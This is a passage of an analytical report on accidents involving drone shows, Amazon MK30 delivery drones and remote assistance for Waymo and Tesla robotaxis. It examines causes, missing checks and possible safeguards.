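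Then about five drones did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi access points, and about five minutes before showtime all 500 drones were on the network. The crew then did a "soft reboot" of the whole fleet to put it into "show ready" mode. Afterward, everything showed green except on two drones. The crew removed those two, armed the rest and started the countdown.

The drones did not rise in even layers as they should have. As they lit up and moved into the first picture of the animation, they shifted position and height and hit each other. Video shows many drones falling and one streaking towards the audience. The fire department learned of an injured person at about 6:48 p.m., according to a city statement in ClickOrlando (2024), and paramedics were already in a tent about 50 feet away. The city cancelled the 8 p.m. show. The event usually drew about 25,000 people.

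The pilot let the remaining drones finish the show. He told the NTSB that he had monitored them by eye and on the ground station, and had judged continuing to be safest given the steps needed to pause the show, the work of recovering drones in mid-air and their planned flight paths. There were no more incidents during the show. His reasoning is plausible, since a pause would have interrupted hundreds of drones whose positions were already in doubt. But he continued the show near a crowd without knowing why the first drones had collided.

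The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, has since given the company's pilots less discretion in at least one place. Its *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for shows at a site in Blue Ridge, Texas, requires an immediate landing after any collision between drones that does not lead to a normal failsafe response. If five or more drones behave abnormally, the pilot must hold the show and land them. Those terms would have ended the Orlando show early, but the certificate does not establish which rules applied in 2024.

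### What changed between the preliminary and final findings

| | Preliminary report, January 2025 | Final findings as reported by WDBO, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| File with final flight paths | Not sent to the drones | Not mentioned |
| Centre of the show | "Not completely aligned" | About 5 metres from the intended place |
| Heading of the show | Rotated by 7 degrees | Rotated by about 7 degrees, which moved the show about 18 metres closer to spectators |
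| Update after the crew adjusted the centre | Not mentioned | Reached 498 of the 500 drones |
| Fence setting | 5 metres instead of the standard 1 metre | The same; the company had changed its standard 12 days earlier |
| Probable cause | None, as usual at this stage | The pilot's failure to position the centre over the launch site |

The final findings deserve more weight than the preliminary report, which relied heavily on information from the pilot and the company. The NTSB did not travel to the scene, but its laboratory later had the memory cards of about 42 drones to analyse. Headlines in January 2025 went further than the preliminary report. For example, FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* presented the missing file as the cause before the NTSB had named one.

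It is still unclear what happened to the missing file. The drones flew to their places in the animation, so they must have held some flight data, perhaps an earlier version. If 498 of them received the adjusted centre, the crew had successfully sent at least one late update. Both accounts can be true if the crew sent the centre and the flight paths in separate files. Or the company's first diagnosis may have been wrong.

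There is a similar question about the number 498. The crew removed two drones before launch, and two drones missed the update. If these were the same two, the incomplete update did no harm, because every drone in the air had the same centre. If they were different, two drones flew with a different centre from the rest.

### How a misplaced show causes collisions

According to WDBO, the misplaced centre caused the system to assign drones to the wrong flight paths, so that several crossed during take-off. Moving or turning an entire show does not by itself make drones collide, because the distances between them stay the same.

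A simplified example shows how a 5-metre error could cause collisions. Suppose ten drones stand in a row, one metre apart, and a flight path should begin directly above each one. The pilot enters the centre 5 metres too far to the right. The first five paths now begin above drones 6 to 10, and the other five begin above empty ground. If the software matches each drone to the nearest free path, drones 6 to 10 take the first five and rise straight up. Drones 1 to 5 must then fly past the far end of the row, through the space the others are rising into. The real software may match drones to paths differently, and the real grid had two dimensions.

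Timing errors can also put drones out of sync. At the Royal Hospital Chelsea in London on 15 August 2025, 17 drones in a swarm of 700 missed the "start show" command during a test flight because of poor radio reception. The operator sent the command again, so the 17 started late. Sixteen drones collided and fell into the safety zone, and another ten returned to their starting point, according to AAIB (2025), a list of operators' reports that the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch published but has not verified. Those 26 drones must include at least nine that had started on time. The operator planned to use a larger antenna and an automatic start timer, so that the drones would not all need to receive a command at the moment the show began.

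### Seven degrees and a wrong fence

The wrong heading affected the audience more than it affected the spacing of the drones. When a show turns about a fixed point, a drone at distance *r* from that point ends up 2*r* × sin(3.5°), or about 12% of *r*, from its intended place. The error is 1.2 metres for a drone 10 metres from the point and 12.2 metres for a drone 100 metres away.

If the rotation caused all of the reported 18-metre shift, the drones would have been about 147 metres from the point the show rotated around. If the misplaced centre caused 5 metres of the shift, they would have been about 106 metres away. Either distance is consistent with a show that rotated around the launch site on the peninsula while the drones flew over the lake. The shift was mostly sideways, so it moved the show closer to people on one side of the lake and further from those on the other.

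The fence was the geofence meant to contain the show. The FAA waiver for Texas describes how such fences work at a drone show. A drone that crosses an inner "soft" fence must return home or land, and if it reaches the outer "hard" fence, its motors must switch off. The area beyond the hard fence is closed to spectators and wide enough for a drone to fall into after losing power. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that lost power at a height of 60 metres while travelling sideways at 5 metres per second would fall for about 3.5 seconds and land about 17 metres away.

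In Orlando, the pilot's laptop set the hard fence's buffer to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre. The buffer adds room for the drones, so a larger one moves the fence outwards and leaves less empty ground between it and the crowd. The setting removed 4 metres of that ground and the rotation up to 18, so together they could have brought the fence about 22 metres closer to some spectators. Some press reports reversed the two buffer figures, probably because a larger buffer sounds safer. It is not publicly known whether the drone that hit the boy crossed the fence, or whether its motors were still running.

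Five metres had been the correct value until 12 days before the show, when the company lowered its standard. The pilot did not update the laptop, so it kept the old setting, much as TuSimple's truck had kept an old steering command.

### Why green did not mean ready

The preliminary report does not list the checks behind the green status. If its account of the missing file is right, the checks did not cover whether each drone had its final flight paths. A drone with a charged battery and a good radio link may have no flight file, a file from an earlier version of the show, or the newest file with the wrong centre. A light that depends only on the drone's health is green in all three cases.

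The wrong centre is the hardest error to detect electronically. If every drone stores the same wrong value, comparing the drones with each other or with the laptop shows no difference, and a read-back check of the stored data would also pass. Someone has to check the value against a measurement on the ground, such as the coordinates at the middle of the grid. The same is true of the heading.

The crew also had some reason to trust the display. It had shown the five drones that rejected their launch data, so they could reasonably have expected it to show any other failed upload. They had about five minutes to complete the reboot, remove two drones, arm the fleet and run the countdown, which left little time to look for problems that the screen didn't show.

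Drone show crews commonly depend on the screen in this way, because no pilot can inspect hundreds of drones one by one. In its final report on a swarm accident in Australia, the country's transport safety investigator described crews as "highly dependent" on the ground-station software and its data (ATSB, 2025). That software had no active alert for excessive wind, and the investigator recommended that the manufacturer add one.

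The FAA waiver requires the ground station to display each drone's altitude, position, direction, speed, signal strength and battery condition. None of these would reveal a wrong flight file before take-off. The waiver also requires the operator to upload the flight plan to every drone, but it does not require the ground station to display confirmation of the upload.

### The pilot, the company and the regulator

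The day after the preliminary report came out, Sky Elements called the accident "an isolated incident involving actions outside the scope of our established operating procedures" and attributed this view to the NTSB, according to FOX 35 Orlando. The report did find that the safety area fell short of company standards, but it did not call the accident isolated.

The final findings partly support the company, because the probable cause concerns the pilot's mistake. But investigators also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for independently verifying critical settings before launch, WDBO reported. The wrong centre, the wrong heading, the incomplete update and the old fence setting all went unnoticed on the same evening. One careless pilot could have made all four errors, but a company that flies over crowds should expect such mistakes and have a second person check the settings.

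Sky Elements proposed to allow more time on site before each show, have a chief pilot or second-in-command confirm that the crew had completed every step, and train its pilots further. It later said that two licensed pilots would fly each show and independently confirm the preflight procedures. These measures address the time pressure and the missing cross-check, but they all rely on people, whereas TuSimple changed its software so that a crew could no longer make the same mistake. A second pilot would also miss a wrong centre if they checked only the same green display.

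Within days of the accident, the FAA suspended Sky Elements' waiver for light shows, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *FAA announces suspension restricting drone company after holiday show mishap*. The company needed the waiver because US rules normally allow a pilot to fly only one small drone at a time. In April 2025, well before the NTSB finished its work, a new waiver allowed the company to resume flights at the Universal Orlando theme park, FOX 35 Orlando's *Universal Orlando drones* reported. The FAA also suspended the pilot's licence for "multiple safety violations" at Lake Eola (FAA, 2026).

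The 2026 waiver for Texas allows up to 18,825 drones and has several rules that would have applied to the Orlando errors. A second licensed pilot must agree to the final show plan, and both pilots must sign the preflight checklist. Any change to the show that could affect the flight area, the fences or the direction of flight requires a new checklist. But for some drones, the company may replace the second pilot with its own "Virtual Co-Pilot" process, which the waiver does not describe.

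### The worn motor in Durham

On 29 March 2025, three months after the Orlando accident, another Uvify IFO began to climb out of formation while flying in a swarm of 540 at a show in Durham, England. It reached 196 metres, outside its geofence, where its motors cut out automatically. It fell into a hedge 50 metres beyond the edge of the empty safety area, injuring nobody, according to the AAIB's *Uvify IFO* (2025).

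The operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vertical vibrations, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimates of its position and altitude. The software calculated that the drone was descending and added thrust, which made it climb. The AAIB based its short report on a form from the pilot, so the diagnosis comes from the companies involved.

In Durham the crew had apparently loaded the right data, and the trouble began with the condition of one drone. The other 539 were not affected, whereas a wrong show centre applies to every drone that receives it. The geofence also failed for a different reason. In Orlando it was in the wrong place, but in Durham the drone's estimate of its position was wrong, and a geofence that relies on that estimate may act too late.

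A worn part is a mechanical failure, so it does not meet the test of cause used for the other accidents. It would also be an operations failure if a reasonable inspection should have found the wear, but the AAIB's report does not cover earlier inspections. The operator decided to inspect the motors on all its drones and replace any worn ones. It also planned to work with the manufacturers to stop positioning errors from taking a drone outside the geofence, and to use a larger safety area until the motor work and the positioning fix were complete.

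## Amazon's delivery drones: a faulty update in 2024 and an unseen crane in 2025

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Wrong altitude readings led their software to register a landing and switch off the motors while the drones were still about 200 feet up. The drone in Durham had instead climbed, because its software wrongly calculated that it was sinking. Ten months after the Pendleton crashes, two more Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. In both places, the second drone crashed within ten minutes of the first, from the same cause, and nobody was seriously hurt.

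All four were MK30s, the model that Amazon's drone service, Prime Air, began using for deliveries in November 2024. An MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers and then cruises like a plane at about 67 mph. It drops a package of up to five pounds from about 13 feet and flies back to base to land.

### A landing at 217 feet

The first drone at Pendleton had delivered a package to a dummy house and returned to an asphalt pad. Shortly before 10 a.m., at 217 feet (66 metres), it cut power to all its propellers. Four minutes later, another drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres), above a taxiway. These details come from *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article republished in Claims Journal. Without air resistance, a drone would fall 66 metres in 3.7 seconds and hit the ground at about 80 mph.

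In its final finding, the NTSB listed the probable cause of the accident (WPR25LA063) as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the board's record.

According to Bloomberg's reconstruction from NTSB documents, the drones' lidar sensors gave faulty readings after the update. The flight software calculated from these readings that the drones were on the ground, so it stopped the propellers, as it should after a landing.

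A lidar measures height by timing a pulse of light to the ground and back. The round trip takes about 440 billionths of a second from 66 metres. If a raindrop or a speck of dust one metre below the drone reflects part of the pulse, an echo returns after about 7 billionths of a second. Software that uses the earliest echo would calculate that the drone is one metre above the ground. Programmers write filters to discard these weak, early echoes, and an update that loosened such a filter could produce an error like the one at Pendleton. Amazon has not explained what its update changed.

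None of these accounts mentions a mistake by a learned model, and perfect recognition of the scene would not have helped, because the drone's software had already registered a landing. By the test of cause used for the earlier accidents, this was a software-process failure. It resembles the Pony.ai crash in that ordinary code got the machine's position wrong and shut it down while it was moving, though a drone, unlike a car, falls when it loses power.

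### Was it raining?

In January 2025, Bloomberg first linked the crashes to light rain, as GeekWire reported at the time. Bloomberg's May article added that, according to the NTSB, the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. But the trade magazine FLYING later reported, in *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, that the NTSB had found no rain in the area that day, according to its final report.

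The board's record lists the weather only as "VMC" (visual meteorological conditions), meaning that visibility and distance from clouds were good enough to fly by sight, which is possible in light rain. A shower could also have crossed the range without reaching the nearest weather station. Still, a final report deserves more weight than documents from an unfinished investigation, and the probable cause does not include rain. Bloomberg and the NTSB agree that the update led to the wrong altitude and differ only on what triggered the error.

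Which test would have caught the fault depends on what triggered it. If the air was dry, the new software failed in ordinary conditions, and almost any test at normal flying height might have exposed the problem. If it was raining, Amazon needed to test the new version in rain. According to Amazon, engineers had tested the MK30 for light rain during development by submerging spinning motors and spraying the drone from several angles. Those tests show whether the hardware survives water, but they reveal little about how later software will process a lidar echo from a raindrop.

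Programmers call this kind of fault a regression, meaning that an update breaks something that used to work. The MK30 had completed more than 6,300 flights before it entered service, including 360 hours of certification flying for the FAA. But a flight tests only the software on board at the time, so a later update can invalidate some of the test results.

Engineers usually guard against faulty updates by repeating old tests on every new version, and they can do some of this on the ground. Suppose Amazon had stored the lidar data from a thousand earlier flights in clear air, drizzle and dust. Engineers could run the data through the new software overnight and reject the update if it ever registered a landing while the drone was still more than a metre above the ground. Replays cover only conditions recorded on earlier flights, so test flights are still necessary.

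In Amazon's defence, the update failed at a closed test range, which exists to find such faults. FLYING reported that the company was testing a software upgrade when the drones crashed. Amazon told GeekWire that these tests push its aircraft "past their limits". That explanation is less convincing for this accident, because a drone designed for light rain should be able to return to its pad in light rain.

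### One reading for an irreversible step

The previous model, the MK27, had two squat switches, which are metal prongs under the drone that the ground pushed in when it landed. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the MK27 confirmed a landing only if at least two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30, and three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes.

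That is probably right, given the logic those people described. If only the lidar wrongly reports the ground, both switches are still extended, and the motors keep running because two of the three sensors still indicate that the drone is in the air. If each sensor gave a false landing signal on one flight in 10,000, for unrelated reasons, two would do so on the same flight about three times in 100 million flights.

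That benefit depends on the sensors failing for unrelated reasons. Two lidars looking through the same drizzle could both be wrong and outvote a correct third sensor. Mud could also jam both squat switches, but neither rain nor a change to the lidar software would push them in.

Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting "misleading". Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She added that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models. Bloomberg did not name its sources, and removing the switches was one of many changes between the models, so some caution is fair. But if working substitutes for the switches were already on board that December, a wrong lidar altitude should not have been enough to stop the motors. Either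 Amazon added the substitutes later, or the update affected them too.

Amazon had also advertised redundant flight systems in which no single failure could cause a loss of control. A separate computer monitors the main flight controller and can hand the drone over to a backup. This protects against a broken controller but would not help if both controllers received the same wrong altitude and correctly followed the rule for a landed drone.

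Amazon could have made the shutdown safer without adding a sensor. If the lidar takes ten readings a second, a jump from 66 metres to zero between two readings would mean the drone had descended at almost twice the speed of sound. Software can reject such a jump, although it might miss an error that grew slowly. It can also reduce the thrust slightly before cutting it. A drone on the ground stays still, while a flying drone begins to sink and its motion sensors register the drop.

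If the motors stop too early, the drone crashes, whereas running them for a few seconds too long after a landing only wastes some battery and makes the ground crew wait. It is therefore sensible to require more evidence for switching the motors off than for leaving them on.

### The pause and the repair

Amazon continued delivering to customers for a month after the crashes, then paused the service on 17 January 2025. It said the crashes were "not the primary reason" for the pause. Continuing to fly was reasonable if the delivery drones still had the older software, but Amazon has not said which version they used.

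Amazon publicly attributed the pause to dust. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it wrote that dust could, in rare cases, interfere with the MK30's altitude sensor, and that it "hadn't encountered any actual safety issues in flights". But a wrong altitude reading had brought down two drones in Oregon a few weeks earlier, so the statement can be true only if it refers to problems caused by dust or to customer flights.

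The FAA approved Amazon's changes on 12 March 2025, and deliveries resumed within weeks. An agency spokesperson told Bloomberg that the changes included adjustments to the altitude-sensing systems. Kudrna would not describe the systems but said Amazon now used several sensor inputs, so that a wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident. If so, Amazon's repair went further than Pony.ai's, which, according to its recall report, removed only the cause of one false alarm.

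### The crane in Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones struck a mobile crane about 1.25 miles north-east of Amazon's delivery centre in Tolleson. Both batteries caught fire. The NTSB lists no injuries, but police said one person was treated for smoke inhalation, according to The Washington Times (2025).

The board has published factual reports on both drones but no probable cause. NTSB Reports, a search site independent of the board, reproduces them as *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA*. Amazon told investigators that ground crews normally scan the surroundings from a rooftop twice a day, in the morning and around midday. That day's morning scan, at about 06:58, found no obstacles. The crane went up between 07:30 and 08:00.

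The scan may have been accurate. The crane had arrived at the building site at 05:30, but at 06:58 it was still folded and posed no danger to a drone at 200 feet. When the first drone struck the crane, the scan was two hours and 51 minutes old, and the next one was about two hours away. Like the steering command in TuSimple's truck, the scan result was appropriate at the time but didn't expire soon enough for the way Amazon was using it.

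More frequent scans would reduce the risk. With scans at about 07:00 and 12:00, a crane raised at a random moment between them goes unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. Hourly scans would cut that to 30 minutes. But this crane took at most half an hour to set up, so even hourly scans would leave time for a drone to hit a new one. A crew that also recorded folded cranes could ask the builders when they planned to raise them, and dispatchers could close the route before then.

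Flying higher would have been only a limited safeguard. The crane's operator estimated that its top was at 197 feet, almost exactly the drones' planned altitude, but cranes of this model can reach about 300 feet.

Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the day after the crash and resumed them a day later. According to Reuters (2025), Amazon spokesperson Terrence Clark said an internal review had found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology. The company still introduced "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to look for moving obstructions such as cranes.

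### Why the drones did not avoid it

The collisions happened in daylight, with calm wind, no low cloud and ten miles of visibility, so the weather does not explain them. Each drone carried cameras and used machine-learning models to interpret the images.

Amazon says the MK30 can steer around obstacles missing from satellite images, such as trampolines and clotheslines, as it descends to a delivery. While the drone is cruising, Amazon says, it uses its cameras to decide whether to dodge other aircraft. In a separate article about proposed drone rules, Amazon wrote that its detect-and-avoid system "protects against traditional aircraft" and listed planes, helicopters, balloons and paragliders, but not cranes. But FLYING's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval* had described the system as able to dodge "other obstacles" too.

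In February 2025, Amazon staff at Pendleton put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30 to test how the MK30 would land when it could not proceed normally. That test also ended in a collision, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). It involved a hovering drone, a much easier situation than approaching a crane at cruising speed.

At 67 mph, an MK30 travels 30 metres a second. If it can accelerate sideways at 3 metres per second squared, it takes about 3.2 seconds to move 15 metres to one side. The software would therefore have to recognise the boom from roughly 100 metres away, or farther if it needed time to confirm the detection. The top of the crane was an open lattice, which is harder to detect at that distance than the solid body of an aircraft.

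If Amazon designed the system to look only for aircraft during cruise, the learned model may have worked as intended. The rooftop scan was then the main protection against cranes, and the failure was relying on a scan that was hours old. If Amazon expected the system to avoid any obstacle, the software missed a large crane in clear weather, twice. Clark's statement that there was no issue with the technology makes sense only if the drones were not designed to avoid cranes during cruise.

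Under the strict test of cause, the crane collisions would count as at least partly a perception failure, because a model that recognised everything around it would have detected the boom, and a drone that acted on the detection could have flown around it. An up-to-date survey would also have prevented both collisions. It is fairest to classify them as an operations failure with a possible contribution from perception, and a count of accidents should record both factors. FLYING also describes an MK30 that clipped an internet cable after a delivery in Texas in November 2025. That may be a clearer case of missed detection, but its cause is unconfirmed.

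### Seven minutes to stop the next launch

The case for an operations failure is stronger for the second drone. The table gives the times from the two flight records.

| Event | First drone | Second drone |
|---|---|---|
| Switched on | 09:24:40 | 09:40:10 |
| Began flight checks | 09:47:10 | 09:41:27 |
| Left the delivery centre | 09:47:24 | 09:56:25 |
| Turned east | 09:48:08 | 09:57:30 |
| Last recorded at about 200 feet | 09:49:03 | 09:58:04 |
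| Last contact | 09:49:03 | 09:58:08, at about 60 feet |

The first drone's data stopped seven minutes and 22 seconds before the second drone left. The NTSB describes the two departures as "about 10 minutes" apart, but the recorded times are nine minutes and one second apart. The crane's operator felt the first impact at 09:49, which matches the drone's record. A clock error of about a minute would not change the order of events.

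The records do not show exactly when each drone hit the crane. The first drone's last recorded position was about 150 feet west of the crane, less than two seconds away at cruising speed. The second drone dropped about 140 feet in its last four seconds, and FLYING notes that this may have happened before or after it hit the crane. The drop averaged about 25 mph, which looks more like a fall than a controlled landing. It began 99 seconds after departure, and the first drone's data had also ended 99 seconds after its own departure, which suggests that the second drone had just hit the boom. The crane's operator estimated that both drones struck at 150 to 165 feet, well below their recorded cruising height, so either the estimate is too low or the drones had lost height just before impact.

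An interlock that held drones on the ground whenever another drone's data stopped unexpectedly could have prevented the second launch, even if nobody knew about the crane. At 09:49 the second drone had finished its checks and was waiting at the delivery centre. With a limit of 30 seconds without data, the interlock would have taken effect almost seven minutes before the launch. A remote pilot would then have had to establish where the missing drone was and why its data had stopped before releasing the next one.

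Such a rule would sometimes delay deliveries unnecessarily, because radio links also fail when a drone is flying normally. If the link came back, the pilot could lift the block at once. Amazon could also block only routes that pass near the drone's last known position, but that would be too narrow if the cause was a software fault shared by every drone.

An unexplained crash is a strong reason to wait before flying again, even when crashes are rare. Suppose one flight in 10,000 ends in a crash, and one crash in 20 has a cause that would also destroy the next drone. After a crash, the next drone's risk of crashing is at least 5%, 500 times the normal risk. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, similarly argued in a comment to the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes suggest "a systemic problem".

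The factual reports do not record when Amazon's staff noticed that the first drone was missing. They may not have known by 09:56, which would mean the monitoring was too slow, or they may have known but had no rule requiring them to stop launches. The two problems need different remedies. To prevent the next launch, staff need both an alarm before the drone leaves and a rule that requires them to act on it.

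A ban on launches after the first crash would probably not have saved the second drone at Pendleton. The crashes were only four minutes apart, so that drone was probably already in the air and would still have had to land using the faulty software. At Tolleson, the second drone was safe until a person or an automated system released it for launch. The extra inspections that Amazon announced can shorten the time a new crane goes unnoticed, but they would not stop the next drone from launching after one has disappeared.

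## Remote workers who gave wrong answers or drove into obstacles

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus as the law required, then drove past it because a remote worker had given the software a wrong answer. Remote drivers working for Tesla crashed two cars in the same city and a third in Houston. In all four cases, a person's intervention led to the violation or crash. At Tolleson, by contrast, a person could have saved Amazon's drone by stepping in before the second launch.

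### One question and a one-word answer

The Waymo car, a Jaguar with nobody inside, was heading east on an undivided road at about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather. A school bus heading west had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

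The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind the Waymo followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none hit anyone.

Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars had prompted the question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, so the software might have sent the question even if no cars had passed. The board has not named a probable cause.

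The prompt combined the questions of whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A worker would answer "No" after seeing a bus with no lit lamp or after mistaking the bus for something else. The NTSB has not reported which mistake the worker made, or what the worker could see. A strobe is dark between flashes, so a still picture or choppy video could have shown the lamps unlit. A question about the stop arms would have directed the worker to a signal that stays visible between flashes.

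The prompt, worded as a factual question, also did not explain that answering "No" would allow the car to drive past children boarding a bus. "Is it legal to pass this bus now?" would have made this clearer. A "cannot tell" button would have given an unsure worker a safe reply, though Waymo may already have one. A wrong "No" could have put a child in front of a moving car, which is much worse than keeping an empty car waiting a little longer after a wrong "Yes".

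The weight the software gives to an answer matters as much as the wording. Suppose the car's recognition software gives a 90% probability that the signals are on, and remote workers who are asked whether they are on answer wrongly 2% of the time. In 1,000 such scenes, the signals are on in 900, and workers wrongly answer "No" in 18 of them. The signals are off in the other 100, and workers correctly answer "No" in 98. Of the 116 "No" answers, 18 are wrong, or about 16%.

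Software that combined the worker's answer with its own estimate would therefore keep the car waiting or ask a second worker, but if it treated the answer as final, it would pass an active school bus about once for every six "No" answers. Waymo has not published how its software weighs answers, but in Austin a worker's "No" was enough to make a car that had correctly stopped drive on.

In its letter to Senator Markey, published with Interiano's, Waymo claimed that its cars can refuse unsafe advice. It supported this with a video of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car could do this because its sensors can detect a cyclist directly. Beside the school bus, the lane ahead was presumably clear, and driving on was illegal only because of what the lights and stop arms meant, which was what the software had asked about. A car can check a suggested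 path against its sensors, but when it asks a question because it is unsure, it has much less to check the answer against.

The incident came a month after Waymo recalled its cars over software that let them pass stopped school buses. It counts as a model failure under the strict test of cause, but it was also an operations failure, because a correct answer from the remote worker in Michigan would have prevented it.

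The five human drivers who passed the bus broke the same law without any remote advice, and the Waymo behaved better than they did until it received the remote worker's answer. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey that estimated about 39.3 million illegal passes of school buses in a year.

### Tesla's three crashes under remote control

In July 2025, a Tesla Model Y in Austin stopped at the right side of a street and would not move. The safety driver, whom Tesla calls a safety monitor, asked for support. A remote driver took over, turned left, and drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla reported a minor injury that did not require a hospital stay.

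In January 2026, another safety driver in Austin asked for help with navigation. A remote driver took over while the car was stationary and drove it straight into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. The crash scraped the front-left bodywork and tyre but injured nobody.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither car had passengers and both had a safety driver behind the wheel, so the person hurt in July was presumably the safety driver. The safety drivers could see the kerb and the fence directly. Tesla has not said why they needed a remote driver or whether they tried to brake.

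The third crash happened in May 2026 in Houston, where Tesla had only three active cars. A remote worker was recovering a car that had stopped on a dead-end residential road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a "hidden tree stump" at 2 mph, according to the company filing quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. Tesla reported minor damage and no injuries, and Electrek's account does not mention anyone aboard.

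For months, the public could not have known that remote drivers were involved in the Austin crashes, because Tesla had marked every crash narrative as confidential, arguing that disclosure would harm it financially. Electrek lists the automated driving system as engaged in all 17 crashes that Tesla reported between July 2025 and March 2026, including these two, so a reader without the narratives would probably have blamed the software for hitting the fence.

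In May 2026 Tesla refiled its older reports with the narratives visible. The Houston report, filed later, was the first of the company's 22 reports to list the operator as remote.

The crash narratives were mostly favorable to Tesla. In about half of the 17 crashes, another road user ran into the Tesla, often while the Tesla was stopped. In eight, the Tesla hit a stationary object. Remote drivers were in control in two of those eight.

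Both companies could have disclosed these events earlier. Tesla described its remote drivers' powers in a letter to Markey on 26 March 2026 but mentioned neither Austin crash. Waymo's letter, dated five weeks after the school bus incident, did not mention it. The NTSB made the incident public two weeks after that letter.

### How advice and remote driving go wrong

Both Austin crashes happened within Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving. The limit does reduce the harm, because a car at 9 mph has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph.

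Delay is probably not the main problem at such speeds. At 9 mph a car covers four metres a second, so a driver in the car who takes one second to react travels four metres before braking. If a remote driver reacts just as quickly, but the video arrives a quarter of a second late and the braking command takes another quarter of a second to reach the car, the car travels six metres. At 2 mph, the same delay adds less than half a metre.

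The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla has not disclosed its delay. A poor view of the surroundings seems a more likely reason for someone to steer up a kerb than a delay in which the car travels two extra metres. A camera image makes distances harder to judge, and a remote driver cannot feel the car tilt as it leaves the road.

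Tesla told Markey that remote driving can start only when the car is stopped, and that it limits speed and acceleration and checks the connection. It did not mention an interlock that would stop the car before it hit something. The car's own recognition software might well have detected a fence or a barricade, and a remote driver's command does not have to override it.

Waymo's automated driving system keeps checking for obstacles while it follows a remote worker's advice. If a worker had suggested a path through the fence, the car should have rejected it. This design would probably have prevented both of Tesla's Austin crashes. It might not have prevented the Houston crash, because the sensors might also have missed a stump hidden in grass.

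An adviser's mistakes are more likely to come from misreading a scene, such as whether a bus is loading or a police officer is waving the car through. A remote driver can make the same mistakes and can also misjudge distances, so advice is the safer design in that respect.

If remote workers can only advise a car, it may stay stuck when its software cannot find a way forward. Someone may then have to travel to the car while it blocks the road. Tesla gives this as its reason for allowing remote driving. Waymo's compromise is an unused tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder, limited to 2 mph and fixed steering angles. Collisions can still happen at that speed, as Tesla's Houston crash did.

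Delay can also make a remote worker's advice out of date. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but a bus could put out its stop arms in the seconds after the worker has looked. The car therefore has to check the scene again before it moves. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told Markey that its system blocks expired commands, a protection that TuSimple's truck apparently lacked. An outdated picture probably does not explain the Austin answer, because the bus appears to have had its signals on from the time the Waymo stopped until the Waymo passed it.

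### When approval becomes routine

At May Mobility and Motional, a robotaxi developer, the vehicle can propose a plan for a remote worker to approve. This adds safety only if the worker would notice a bad plan. If 99 of every 100 proposals are sound, a worker who approves all of them without looking is right 99% of the time and very quick. That worker would do well on correctness and handling time, which Waymo uses to score its remote workers.

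The same habit can lead a worker to answer "No" wrongly. If cars often send questions about school buses with their signals off, "No" is usually correct, and a busy worker may begin to expect it. There is no public evidence that this happened in Austin, and Waymo has not published how often "No" is the right answer.

Companies can check whether workers give the usual answer out of habit by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the live queue, including many in which the usual answer is wrong. Waymo already uses recorded events in training and reviews a sample of its workers' answers. When a worker makes a mistake, it immediately withdraws their certification until they complete more training. This may correct a careless worker, but it doesn't make an ambiguous question clearer for the next one.

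### The missing denominator

Remote help probably succeeds far more often than it fails. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before a worker replies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the fleet drives more than four million miles a week. One worker is on duty for about every 43 cars, so the workers could not be steering most of the fleet even if they had the controls.

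Motional told Markey that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its vehicles. It also reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 but only about 6% in 2026, because its software had improved at driving around them. This suggests that remote workers' answers can help engineers reduce the need for remote assistance.

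Waymo also reported 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million driverless miles. That count should include crashes that followed bad remote advice, so such advice cannot have caused many serious injuries. But the count leaves out violations that don't end in a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus.

All of these figures come from the companies, and none gives the error rate of remote workers. Crash reports cover only interventions that ended in a collision, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in Tesla's reports ended in one doesn't show how often interventions lead to crashes. Three crashes would be alarming if there had been 30 takeovers but much less so if there had been 30,000, and Tesla has not disclosed the number.

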